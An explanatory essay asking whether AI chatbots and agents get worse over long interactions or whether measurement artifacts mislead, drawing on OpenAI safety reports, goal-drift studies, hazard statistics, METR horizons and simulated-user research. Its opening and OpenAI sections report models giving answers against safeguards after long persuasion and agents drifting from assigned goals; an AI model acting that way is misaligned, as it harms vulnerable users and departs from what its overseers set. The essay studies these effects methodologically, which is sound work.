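# Do AI Models Get Worse Over Long Interactions, or Do the Measurements Mislead?

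## What is claimed, and what could change during a conversation

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. A chatbot such as ChatGPT lets people exchange messages with a model. In an agent, the model issues commands, receives the results and issues more commands until the task ends. A conversation can now reach hundreds of messages, and an agent can work on a single task for hours or days. Many researchers, and some of the companies that build these models, report that as an interaction gets longer, answers become less accurate or less safe, or agents stray from their assigned tasks.

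For chatbots, the claim comes partly from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), the company wrote that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that, as the back-and-forth grows, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade." In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT may correctly point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent, but may offer an answer that goes against the safeguards after many messages over a long period.

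For agents, the claim is usually about goals. Arike and colleagues (2025) defined "goal drift" as an agent's tendency to depart over time from the goal in its instructions, and *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* reports some drift in every agent they evaluated. The newer agents in *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) mostly kept to their goal under pressure, but often drifted when they continued a record begun by a weaker agent that had drifted.

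### How a model carries a conversation

A turn is one message to the model together with its reply. Each time a user sends a message, the software assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives for its next reply: the developer's standing instructions, the earlier messages and replies, and the new message. The part of the context that records earlier turns is the history. The model processes and produces text as tokens, which are often a word or part of a word. It uses the context to compute a probability for every possible next token, the software draws one and appends it to the context, and the process repeats until the reply is complete.

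Write $C_t$ for the context at turn $t$, $u_t$ for the user's message and $r_t$ for the reply. Then

$$r_t \sim p_\theta(\,\cdot \mid C_t), \qquad C_{t+1} = C_t + r_t + u_{t+1}$$

where the plus sign means joining texts end to end, and $\theta$ stands for the weights, the very large set of numbers that training produced. The weights carry no subscript $t$, because a conversation does not alter them. (Servers do keep some intermediate results between turns to save computing. Those results follow from the weights and the context too, so a server could discard them and work them out again.)

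A model has no fatigue state. If someone gives a 200-turn transcript to a fresh copy of the same model, the next reply comes from the same probability distribution as it would have in the original conversation. Human fatigue is different, because a rested nurse who takes over a tired colleague's notes does not become tired by reading them. A break also makes no difference to the model. When a user returns after a week, the distribution is the same unless the software has changed the text or the model in the meantime.

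Safety training is stored in a model's weights, which are the same at message 400 as at message 1, so OpenAI's phrase about safety training degrading cannot be literally true. But how much the model shows the trained behaviour can change when the context is long, strange, or full of a particular person's pleading.

Any change has to come through the text or through the product around the model. The text matters for more than its length because each reply becomes part of the context for the next one. A concession at turn 10 is still there for the model to read at turn 11 and every later turn. Outside researchers have built tests around this. One is SIM-VAIL, an automated audit of chatbots for mental health risks, described by the University of Oxford. Its senior author, Matthew Nour, notes that many benchmarks look at the response to a single message, while important risks may emerge gradually.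 The audit's results suggested that stepping in early, when a conversation starts to escalate, could improve the rest of it, which is what one would expect if the accumulating text causes the problem.

The product can change in several ways while the user sees one unbroken chat. Contexts have a maximum size, so the software may cut old turns or replace them with a summary, and an instruction from turn 2 may be gone by turn 200. The model may also change. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, OpenAI described a router that chooses between faster chat models and slower reasoning models based on the conversation, and said it would soon send some conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model regardless of which model the user had selected. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI reported that by October 2025 it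 was moving sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones and had added reminders to take breaks during long sessions. A break reminder can affect a conversation even if the model never receives it, since it may change what the user types next.

OpenAI has also started to add text of its own. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduces "safety summaries", which are short factual notes on worrying things from earlier conversations. A separate model writes them, and ChatGPT uses them only when a serious safety concern makes them relevant.

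These interventions are more likely at some points in a conversation than at others. A router that reacts to distress will tend to switch to the safer model in the late, difficult turns where researchers would look for a decline, so it could hide that decline. Researchers can avoid most of this problem by sending each context directly to one fixed model, but then they are not studying the system people use.

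### Three claims under one word

"Degradation" runs together three claims that need different evidence. Stating them takes a little more vocabulary. A run is one complete conversation or task from start to finish. A step is one unit of work within it, such as one action or one calculation, and a turn may hold several. The per-step error rate is the chance of an error at a given step. The claims are:

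- (a) Long runs fail more often than short ones.
- (b) The per-step error rate rises as a run goes on.
- (c) The per-step error rate rises because of length itself, meaning the amount of preceding text, whatever that text says.

If length itself raises the error rate, the rate rises over a run, and a rising rate makes long runs fail more often. Neither inference works in reverse. Long runs fail more often even at a steady error rate, because they contain more chances to fail, and a rising error rate may be caused by something other than length.

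People often dismiss a falling curve as an "artifact", but the word means something different for each claim. Under (a), the failures and the curve are both real, and the artifact is the inference that the model changed. A model with a constant error rate of one reply in a hundred will make at least one error in a far larger share of its hundred-turn conversations than of its ten-turn ones.

Under (b), the rise in the measured rate is an artifact, and the model would do just as well on a comparable step late in the run as early. The later steps may be harder, the easy runs may have finished early and dropped out of the average, a simulated user may push harder as the script goes on, or the grader may treat long transcripts differently. More subtly, the model may become more inclined to give one kind of answer without getting worse at telling the cases apart.

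Under (c), the error rate does rise, but the cause is something that accompanies length, not length itself. By turn 80, the context contains more tokens than at turn 5, but it also contains the model's earlier mistakes, a request given in pieces, and possibly an hour of persuasion. To isolate the effect of length, an experimenter has to vary the amount of text while holding the rest fixed, for instance by adding irrelevant text instead of persuasive text.

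An effect caused by a conversation's content rather than its length still matters. A person might argue with a chatbot for three hours and finally get a dangerous answer that it refused to give at the start. The cause may be the arguing, with the token count playing no part. Claim (c) would then be false in this case, but the person would still have the answer. The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If the error rate is constant, the developer has to lower it everywhere or check the work. If the conversation's history is causing the errors, editing or restarting the conversation should help. If length alone is the cause, the developer can shorten contexts or train the model on long ones.

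Comparing early and late replies can also mislead because sometimes the reply ought to change. OpenAI notes that a request that looks ordinary in isolation can mean something else after earlier signs of distress. A model that answered such a request identically at turn 1 and turn 60 would be failing, even though the comparison would show no change.

### OpenAI's tests since the statement

The August 2025 statement included no data. Its hotline example implies a rising error rate, and its wording ("as the back-and-forth grows") suggests that length is the cause. OpenAI has since published many test results, almost all from deliberately hard cases, partly because conversations with signs of suicidal risk are rare. It estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal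 thinking.

The first long-conversation result appeared in that October 2025 post. OpenAI assembled long conversations based on real-world scenarios, chosen because models were likely to fail on them, and estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable. This figure measures reliability in long conversations, whereas the August claim was about how reliability changes as conversations get longer. The new GPT-5 model behaved as desired 91% of the time on a broader set of more than 1,000 hard self-harm and suicide conversations, but the two sets contain different cases, so comparing the scores doesn't show the effect of length. A chart caption in the same post says the October model's safety "holds up better over long conversations". This implies that the older model's safety held up less well, which is the closest this group of publications comes to evidence for claim (b). However,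 the chart concerns people asking for self-harm instructions, and a user who keeps asking adds pressure as well as length, so any decline may not be due to length alone.

The following month, OpenAI published its *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), a safety report that accompanied a new release. In it, OpenAI explained that its offline tests for sensitive situations mostly use very long conversations whose earlier turns already contain bad replies from older models. This is a sensible way to build a hard test, but a poor score doesn't show whether the model is responding to the conversation's length or to the bad replies already in it.

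OpenAI then moved to conversations that develop as they go. As it explained in the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), it built these tests ahead of the launch of GPT-5.3 Instant. A simulated user, realistic but adversarial, talks with the model, and each message depends on what the model has just written. Graders check every reply, where the standard tests check only the last one. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) gives the share of replies that broke no policy for four successive models:

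| Model | Mental health | Emotional reliance | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 0.818 | 0.976 | 0.842 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 1.000 | 0.992 | 0.976 |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0.924 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 0.999 | 0.963 | 0.913 |

These scores pool all the replies in all the conversations. If every conversation had 20 replies, the last score, 0.913, could mean that the model broke policy on 8.7% of replies throughout, or that it broke policy on none of the first ten and 17.4% of the last ten. Only the second pattern fits the August statement. Splitting the same grades by turn would show which pattern occurred, but the simulated user's growing insistence could also explain a decline.

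OpenAI later reported in *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) that GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse on the self-harm part of this test than the model it replaced. But the company saw no increase in undesirable responses during experiments with real users, and said it would investigate the disparity. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports better results for Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol in all three areas. Newer models can therefore do better or worse over a simulated long conversation, but none of these comparisons isolates the effect of length.

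The May 2026 work on context instead measured whether the model noticed that earlier parts of a conversation had changed the meaning of a later request. In long single conversations, OpenAI found that safe responses improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of harm to others. It gave no starting rates, so the size of the remaining problem is unclear. "Degradation" also doesn't describe this failure well, because the task got harder as the evidence was spread over many messages, and the model need not have got worse at anything.

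For agents, OpenAI reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that its models "were worse at remembering instructions on long rollouts" (runs) and that training for this ability produced a model that stayed aligned for longer. It published no numbers. If the claim is right, it is evidence of a real weakness that training can reduce. OpenAI's account does not establish whether the instructions were hard to use because so much text followed them or because of what that text contained.

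### What the human research can lend

Psychologists have argued over curves of this shape for decades. Some study the vigilance decrement, in which people detect fewer signals the longer they keep watch. Others study ego depletion, the claim that using self-control on one task weakens it on the next, though large replications did not find this effect. Both literatures include useful experimental designs, such as ways to separate lost ability from a changed readiness to respond. The errors that misled capable researchers are also useful to know about here, though neither literature is evidence that models get tired.

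## How constant errors add up over many steps

It is easy to calculate how much more often long runs fail when the error rate is steady. Suppose that a model gets each step right with probability $p$, that the steps are independent, and that a single error spoils the run. The chance that the first $n$ steps are all correct is then

$$S(n) = p^n$$

To find the length at which success has fallen to some share $s$, set $p^n = s$ and take logarithms:

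$$n_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

With a 1% error rate ($p = 0.99$), about 61% of runs are clean after 50 steps, half after about 69, and 37% after 100. The success rate falls by almost two-thirds over 100 steps, even though no step is harder than the first. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses the same formula to show how much a small gain in accuracy can increase the number of steps a model completes without an error. Cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.1% moves the point at which half of runs are still clean from step 69 to about step 693. But a user who needs 99% of runs to be clean can rely on the model with the 1% error rate for only one step.

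The arithmetic also applies to attempts to make a model misbehave. A tester who gets many tries is more likely to succeed at least once than a tester who gets only one, even if later tries are no more likely to work than the first.

Real models break both assumptions to some degree. They sometimes notice and correct an error, and Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy per step falls as a task goes on, partly because errors in the history lead to more errors. The formula is still useful as a baseline for how much decline to expect when accuracy per step stays constant.

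### Survival and hazard

The quantity $S(n)$ is a survival curve, the share of runs that have made no error up to step $n$. It can never rise, because a run that has made an error can't go back to having made none. The per-step error rate, or hazard, counts only the runs that were still clean when they reached the step:

$$h(n) = \frac{\text{runs whose first error comes at step } n}{\text{runs with no error before step } n}, \qquad S(n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(1-h(i)\bigr)$$

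In the null model, the hazard stays at 1% while the survival curve falls towards zero. If a model gets worse during a run, the hazard rises.

The survival curve contains the same information, since the hazard is its proportional drop at each step, but a rising hazard is hard to see in the curve by eye. If a second model's hazard climbs steadily from 0.5% to 1.5% over 100 steps, it ends up three times as error-prone as it was at the start, but 37% of its runs are clean, the same as for the model with the constant rate. At step 50, 69% of its runs are clean, compared with 61% for the constant-rate model. With 50 runs of each model, the sampling error on each figure is about 7 percentage points, so a researcher comparing the survival curves could easily miss that only the second model was deteriorating.

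The hazard can be misread later in a test because fewer runs remain error-free, and those that do are not a random sample.

Suppose that half the runs have an error rate of 0.5% per step and the other half 3%, perhaps because they involve different tasks. Neither rate ever changes. A researcher who doesn't know about the two groups, and pools them, will find the following:

| Steps completed | Low-risk runs still clean | High-risk runs still clean | Pooled hazard at the next step |
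|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 1.75% |
| 50 | 78% | 22% | 1.05% |
| 100 | 61% | 5% | 0.68% |
| 200 | 37% | 0.2% | 0.52% |

The model seems to become more reliable as it works, but only because the high-risk runs have dropped out. Medical statisticians know this problem well. *How to interpret hazard ratios* (2026) illustrates it with an imaginary trial in which patients have constant hazards, 0.1 for half of them and 0.5 for the other half. The combined hazard starts at 0.3 and falls towards 0.1 as the high-risk patients die.

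The same effect can hide a real decline in performance. If every run's error rate doubled over the first 100 steps, from 0.5% to 1% in one group and from 3% to 6% in the other, the pooled hazard would still fall, from 1.75% to about 1.1%. But mixing runs with different constant hazards can only make the pooled hazard fall. So if the steps stay equally hard, a rising pooled hazard is better evidence that the runs' error rates changed than a flat one is that they stayed constant.

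### Do agents have a half-life?

A debate about how agents fail has largely been about this problem. The data come from METR, a research non-profit. Nguyen and Fithian explain in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) that METR times software engineers on a suite of tasks (228 in the current version) and runs each agent on the same tasks several times. It then fits a curve of the agent's success rate against the human time. An agent's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives a 50% success rate. Human time serves here as a proxy for the number of steps, and METR warns in *Time horizon limitations* (2026) that the horizon is not the length of time an AI can work independently.

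In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute that a human would need to do the task. He showed that this one-parameter model fits the data roughly as well as METR's two-parameter curve. The 50% horizon would then be a half-life, as in radioactive decay, and doubling a task's length would square the success rate, for example from 50% to 25%. The model also predicts that the 80% horizon is $\ln 0.8/\ln 0.5 \approx 0.32$ times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in the data at the time, the horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of about 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise.

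Hamilton (2026) then fitted a more flexible model, the Weibull curve, in which the hazard may change:

$$S(t) = \exp\left[-\left(\frac{t}{\lambda}\right)^{\kappa}\right]$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the timescale. The hazard is constant if $\kappa = 1$, falls if $\kappa$ is smaller and rises if it is larger. The estimated $\kappa$ was below 1 for every agent and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones. For human engineers it was about 0.37. Hamilton concluded that agents get better as a task goes on. This persuaded Ord to withdraw the constant-hazard hypothesis in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Ord also noted that the data aren't enough to determine which curve to use at high reliability. The Weibull and METR's curve fit about equally well, but the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth as long.

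These fits don't show that agents improve during a task. Each task in METR's suite has only one length, so the curve compares short tasks with different, longer tasks and doesn't track the hazard within any single task. Ord's original paper warned about this in a footnote. If some tasks are easier per minute than others, the successes at long lengths come mostly from the easier ones, and the hazard appears to fall even if it is constant within every task. The human figures have a similar weakness because they pool people of different ability.

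Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, turned the warning into a proof. METR's curve has the form

$$S(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ the steepness. Zhao showed that whenever $\beta$ is at most 1, a set of tasks that each have a constant hazard, but at different rates, can produce exactly this curve. There is a simple way to check whether an agent falls in that range. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the 80% horizon as $h(1/4)^{1/\beta}$, so $\beta$ is at most 1 whenever the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon. For the Weibull curve, the fitted $\kappa$ is only a lower limit on the shape within tasks. When Zhao simulated tasks of varied difficulty with constant hazards, the Weibull fit gave $\kappa = 0.53$, which is lower than the value of about 0.6 that had changed Ord's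 mind.

METR's tasks do seem to vary a great deal in ways other than length. Nguyen and Fithian looked at sets of runs in which one agent attempts the same task several times. If success depended only on the agent and the task's length, about 60% of these sets should be all successes or all failures, but 83% are in the data.

Zhao used the same repeated runs to estimate the hazard within tasks, by comparing the ordinary 50% horizon with a two-success horizon, the task length at which two runs of the same task *both* succeed half the time. Requiring two successes doubles the accumulated risk of failure. If the hazard is constant, doubling the task length also doubles this risk, so the two-success horizon should be half the ordinary one. If the hazard rises during a task, a smaller increase in length doubles the risk, so the two horizons are closer together. The ordinary horizon is $2^{1/k}$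 times the two-success horizon, where $k$ is the true shape within tasks. This ratio is 2 for a constant hazard, about 1.4 for $k = 2$ and about 3.2 for $k = 0.6$.

The ratio was not clearly above 2 for any model in Zhao's main analyses, so the repeated runs provide no evidence of a falling hazard. It was clearly below 2 for the five strongest agents in METR's older data release, even when Zhao compared only runs from separate batches, which suggests a rising hazard. In the newer release, it was clearly below 2 for only three of the five leading agents with enough separate batches, and for none of the ten leading agents when Zhao used all pairs of runs but only the tasks that METR had timed on real people.

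Even a firm estimate of $k$ above 1 could mean either that agents become more likely to fail as they get deeper into a task or that long tasks are disproportionately hard from the start. Zhao points out that distinguishing between these explanations requires observing the same task at several lengths, which METR's suite doesn't allow. METR's data therefore don't show whether agents become more or less reliable as they work.

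### Tasks built from repeated steps

Some experimenters control length by making a model repeat the same small operation many times. Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and other leading models of that year three such tasks, without tools: replacing every letter in a string with the next letter of the alphabet, adding long integers, and multiplying strings of operators from quantum mechanics. On all 19 combinations of model and task, the success rate fell faster than $p^n$. It stayed near perfect for short problems, then collapsed at a characteristic length, which ranged from 7 to 344 positions.

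Mixing can't explain this result, because a mixture of constant error rates makes success fall more slowly than $p^n$. The error rate per position must have been higher in the longer problems. But each length had its own set of problems, and Hou and colleagues marked only whole answers as right or wrong. A model that made more mistakes everywhere in a long string, including on its first letter, would produce the same curve as a model that started well and got worse.

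*Beyond pass@1* (2026) applies the null model to agents. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks. If its error rate were constant, it would succeed on $0.758^4$, or 33.0%, of tasks about four times as long, but it succeeded on only 22.2%. The paper attributes such gaps to agents persisting in an error instead of recovering, but this alone can't explain them, because the null model already treats a single error as fatal. Another result in the paper suggests that the long tasks were harder from the outset, before agents had much time to deteriorate. With GLM-4.5 Air, 1% of runs on short tasks ended before the agent completed the first subtask, compared with 25% on very long tasks.

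Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tested nine models on four kinds of task and found that a constant error rate best described the decline in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task. Mittal nevertheless reports that the hazard rises within a run, because average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third. This average appears to include the steps after a run's first error, and Mittal found that agents rarely recover from one. If so, average accuracy would fall along the run even if the risk of a first error stayed the same, because a run that goes wrong at step 10 would usually get the later steps wrong too.

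In Mittal's projections, the mean reliability per step was 0.61. If every model and task had that reliability, about 2% of eight-step tasks would succeed ($0.61^8$), but the projected rate is 42%. Averaging over models and tasks with very different error rates would produce a gap like this, because the most reliable combinations account for nearly all of the successes on long tasks.

### Serval's 400-step ledger

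*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) avoided several of these difficulties by scoring every step of one long task. The main model was Qwen3-8B, a small open model, set to answer without writing out its reasoning first. It received the rules of a ledger and then one record per message, each with a four-character code, two integers and a random string. It had to reply with a single line containing a running count of the records, the code in capitals, the sum of the integers and a copy of the string. If the code had already appeared in the ledger, the model had to write "DOUBLON", French for "duplicate", instead of processing the record. Serval placed repeats 5, 40, 150 and 300 steps after the original.

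Each run lasted 400 steps, and the model's own replies, right or wrong, stayed in its history. Serval did 20 runs on one machine and repeated them on another. Copying the string tested whether the model was still reading its input, and every run passed. The context stayed well below its maximum size, so the software never cut any of the history.

Serval scored three components separately: the counter, duplicate recognition, and "local processing", which meant getting the code and the sum right. Earlier scoring gave each line a single label for its highest-ranking error, so if the counter was wrong, a wrong sum on the same line went unrecorded. In one set of 20 runs with added text, the earlier scoring missed 22 of the 44 local-processing errors. Serval rescored everything after an outside review.

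The hazard for duplicate recognition rose from 0.0019 per step before step 200 to 0.011 after it. Seven of the 20 runs made their first such error in the first half, and 12 of the remaining 13 made one in the second. The figures for the second machine were nearly the same. Performance did not worsen on every task, however. The counter made no error in 8,000 steps on either machine. The hazard for local processing stayed between 0.0037 and 0.0049 on the first machine, although the data can't rule out a doubling of the error rate.

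The rise in duplicate errors looks different once the items are separated by type. These are the counts from the first machine:

| Error | Before step 200 | After step 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a repeat from 5 or 40 steps earlier | 7 of 120 | 4 of 100 |
| Missed a repeat from 150 steps earlier | none presented | 20 of 80 |
| Missed a repeat from 300 steps earlier | none presented | 8 of 80 |
| Called a new code a duplicate | 1 of 3,860 | 39 of 3,740 |

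Misses at short distances did not rise. The model missed far more repeats at 150 steps, but these long-distance repeats appeared only in the second half, so part of the increase came from a harder test. False alarms occur on new codes, which are the same kind of item at step 50 and step 350, but by step 350 the model has many more old codes to confuse them with. The experiment can't separate the effect of the number of codes from that of context length or elapsed time. The measured hazard rose nearly sixfold, but this isn't evidence that the model became worse at an equally difficult task.

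Serval also tested the effect of filler text by lengthening the context with a block of unrelated prose and fake codes before each new record. The counter, which had never failed without the filler, failed in 20 of 20 runs on both machines. It rarely recovered, and on the second machine 5,072 of 8,000 lines had the wrong count. Any effect on local processing was far smaller.

Total length doesn't explain this well. The block appeared only in the current message, so at step 100 it made the context just 14% longer. Runs without filler passed that length soon afterwards and counted correctly to step 400. With a shorter block that listed the codes already seen, the first counter error came at a median of step 18, compared with step 114 for the irrelevant block. When Serval replaced the real codes with fake ones, the counter still failed in 19 of 20 runs over 200 steps, so there is no sign that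 the relevance of the codes mattered.

Two follow-ups suggest how the model was counting. In one, Serval changed one count in the model's history by 10, and the model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs. In the other, which lasted 200 steps, the irrelevant block caused counting errors in 15 of 20 runs. When an exact reminder of the last count was added before every record, no runs had errors. With neutral text of the same length instead, 19 did. The model apparently relied on the last number it could find in the text, and the extra blocks interfered with that in a way Serval could not identify.

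These results come from one author, one artificial task and one family of small models. Serval also chose step 200 as the dividing line after seeing preliminary results from three of the 20 runs, although the rise also appears in the other 17. Larger models in the same family made fewer duplicate errors, but not all results changed smoothly with size. Without filler, the counter failed in 14 of 20 runs with the 4-billion-parameter model, in none with the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models, and in two with the 32-billion-parameter model, where Serval had predicted none.

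## Changes in the sample, the simulated user and the grader

All of Serval's runs lasted 400 steps, the records did not depend on the model's replies, and each line had a single right answer. Studies of conversation can rarely meet all three conditions. Real conversations end at different times, a second language model often plays the user, and a third often does the grading. If the sample, the simulated user or the grader changes as conversations get longer, the score can fall even though the model under test does as well as before.

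### Which conversations reach the late turns

A score for turn 6 can only come from conversations that lasted at least six turns. Suppose a model has 100 easy conversations, in which it answers 90% of questions correctly and the user leaves after turn 3. It also has 100 hard ones, in which it answers 60% correctly and the user stays until turn 6.

| Turns | Easy conversations | Hard conversations | Average accuracy |
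|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 100, at 90% | 100, at 60% | 75% |
| 4 to 6 | none | 100, at 60% | 60% |

The average drops by 15 points after turn 3, even though no conversation gets worse. This bias is the opposite of the one in the pooled hazard, because here the easy conversations drop out. If frustrated users gave up on the hard conversations instead, the model would seem to improve.

Researchers can check whether a changing sample explains a change in accuracy by following a fixed cohort, meaning the same conversations at every turn. A researcher who used only the 100 conversations that reached turn 6 would find 60% accuracy throughout. This works as long as the model's answers don't affect who stays. If users leave whenever the first answer is wrong, every conversation that reaches turn 2 has a perfect score at turn 1, so the cohort's accuracy falls from 100% even if the model gets no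 worse. Researchers can avoid this problem by setting the number of turns before each conversation starts.

In *THREADMED-QA*, Munnangi and Savage (2026) report a decline that partly passes this check. They collected threads from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where verified physicians answer patients' questions, and tested five models on 238 of the threads. Each model received the patient's first question (turn 0) and then the follow-ups one by one, with its own earlier replies in the history. GPT-4o scored each reply 0, 50 or 100 by comparing it with the physician's.

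| Model | Turn 0 | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turns 3 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 75.2 | 64.3 | 59.0 | 61.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.3 | 51.9 | 47.3 | 46.4 |
| GPT-4o | 58.2 | 51.8 | 50.2 | 52.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.3 | 44.7 | 42.6 | 43.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47.1 | 40.5 | 40.1 | 41.0 |

Every thread has at least three questions, so the first three columns cover the same 238 threads, and a changing sample can't explain the drop from turn 0 to turn 2. The models' answers also couldn't affect which patients kept asking questions, because the patients had finished their threads years earlier.

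After turn 2, the number of threads falls to 109, then 61, then 40. Munnangi and Savage describe GPT-4o and Gemini as levelling off, but a change in the mix of threads could produce a plateau or hide a further decline. They also describe Llama's score as falling at every turn, which can't be right because its average over turns 3 to 5 is higher than its score at turn 2. Plotting only the 40 longest threads from turn 0 would remove the sampling problem, but with so few threads, each of GPT-5's scores would be uncertain by roughly 10 points either way.

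The overall averages also depend on the sample. Munnangi and Savage deliberately included more long threads, so 46% of the test threads have a fourth question, compared with 26% of the collection they came from. GPT-5's overall score of 65.0 would probably be a little different if the test threads had the forum's own mix of lengths.

Even over the first three turns, follow-up questions may be harder than first questions. To test this, Munnangi and Savage replaced the models' earlier replies with the physicians' replies. If the models' own bad answers had caused their scores to decline, the scores should have recovered. Instead, GPT-5's score at turn 2 fell from 59.0 to 50.0, and GPT-4o and Llama also did worse. Claude Haiku's score rose from 47.3 to 50.8, still far below its 72.3 at turn 0, and Gemini's small gain could be chance. Munnangi and Savage conclude that harder questions account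 for most of the decline.

The result is also evidence against length as the main cause. Replacing the models' replies, which averaged between 227 and 386 words, with the physicians', which averaged 62, made the context much shorter, but scores did not generally recover. But "harder" may partly mean that the physician's answer is harder to match. When a patient writes little more than a thank-you, the physician may reply with a list of warning signs, and a model that just responds politely can then score zero, even though it might have listed those signs if the patient had asked.

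Munnangi and Savage also found that errors cluster. Depending on the model, 35% to 44% of replies were wrong after a wrong reply, compared with only 6% to 22% after a correct one. They interpret this as errors compounding. A mixture of easy and hard threads would produce the same pattern even if no reply affected the next. In the invented example above, the error rate over turns 1 to 3 is 34% after an error and 22% after a correct answer. A wider spread of difficulty would make the gap larger.

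### The parole judges

Researchers who study people have had a similar dispute. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) analysed 1,112 rulings by eight judges on Israeli parole boards. Two food breaks divided each day into three sessions, and the judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of each session but almost none at the end. Danziger and colleagues speculated that repeated decisions wore the judges down until they fell back on the easier option of refusing.

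In the same year, Weinshall-Margel and Shapard objected that the order of cases was not random. People involved in the hearings had told them that a board tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and that prisoners without a lawyer usually went last. In their data, prisoners without a lawyer made up about a third of cases and won 15% of the time, compared with 35% for those with one. This order would make approvals fall during a session even if the judges never tired. But it can't explain the whole drop, because even if every prisoner with a lawyer went first, the approval rate would only fall from 35% to 15%.

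Danziger and colleagues replied that the trend remained when they controlled for legal representation. Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, pointed out that they had not reported whether it was still as large. He also showed that approvals could fall even with cases in random order. Favourable rulings took 7.4 minutes on average and unfavourable ones 5.2. Glöckner simulated an unbiased, tireless judge who has an hour per session and postpones a case until after the break if it would run over. With five minutes left, 12% of the favourable cases would fit, compared with 46% of the unfavourable ones. Favourable cases make up 36% of the total, but only about 13% of those short enough to start then. The simulated approval rate began at about 45% and fell almost to zero.

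The simulated judge has to guess how long the next case will take, whereas Danziger and colleagues reported that the real judges knew nothing about upcoming cases. When Glöckner removed this foresight, the decline disappeared. A smaller decline of about 15 points returned once the simulation included a slight correlation between successive rulings and left out the last 5% of cases in each session, as the original graph had. Long cases are more likely to use up the remaining time and are more often favourable, so cutting the end of each session removes too many approvals. Glöckner estimated that these effects could account for 15 to 45 points of the reported drop, but not all of it.

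Two of the original researchers later analyzed new data from the same setting. In Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025), *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, which covered 804 rulings and included the ends of sessions, the approval rate fell from 60% to around 30%, less than half the original drop. Meier and colleagues looked separately at prisoners with and without lawyers and concluded that lawyers did not explain the pattern. They also tested several of Glöckner's predictions and found little evidence that the main cause was judges planning their sessions.

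Position therefore probably has some effect, but the effect is much smaller than the famous graph suggests, and nobody has established that fatigue causes it. Officials told Meier and colleagues that the order of cases was random, but the researchers did not control it. Someone testing a language model can control the order by randomly assigning the same question to turn 5 in some runs and turn 50 in others.

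### The simulated user

Testing with people is slow and expensive, so researchers often instruct a language model to play the user and give it a goal, such as booking a hotel and then a train. The simulated user also works from a growing context, so it may have the same problems as the assistant. If it leaves out a requirement, the assistant may fail the task and be marked down for the simulated user's mistake.

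*Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI* (Mehri, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that simulated users failed on 10% to 40% of the parts of their goals. The researchers also sorted the failures in about 50 conversations by hand. The simulators confused or forgot parts of the goal (33% of failures), contradicted it (23%), stopped too early or never stopped (21%), ran out of turns (12%), or concentrated on one part and neglected the others (11%). A simulator that stops at the wrong time also affects which conversations reach the late turns.

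In *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows*, Teja, Talur and colleagues (2026) tested how simulated users cope with longer tasks. They wrote 500 booking tasks that took 11 to 38 steps and decided in advance which booking attempts would succeed, so almost any departure from the plan was the simulated user's mistake. In one case, the simulated user was supposed to try Monday, Tuesday and then Wednesday, but skipped from Monday to Friday.

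Longer tasks had lower success rates. Teja and colleagues counted a task as successful only if the simulated user made every request correctly and in order, so a constant error rate could explain the drop. Even if the error rate is constant, the user's mistakes can lower the assistant's score more in long conversations than in short ones.

The simulator's performance also depended heavily on how the assistant worded its replies. With Qwen3 235B as the simulated user, 62.8% of tasks succeeded when the assistant only named the task and said whether the attempt had worked. When the assistant repeated the details of the attempt, which gave the user a record of what it had already tried, 92.8% succeeded. An assistant that tends to restate details could outscore an equally capable one because its simulated user makes fewer mistakes.

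Teja and colleagues tried several remedies. Repeating the full goal at every turn lowered success from 72.6% to 64.2%. They also had the simulator write down what it had tried, what had happened and what to do next. Across five styles of assistant, this raised average success from 80.0% to 93.5% and cut the standard deviation from 12.4 points to 2.0. But success fell from 25.2% to 16.8% for the smallest model they tested, and even with these notes, success still declined with length.

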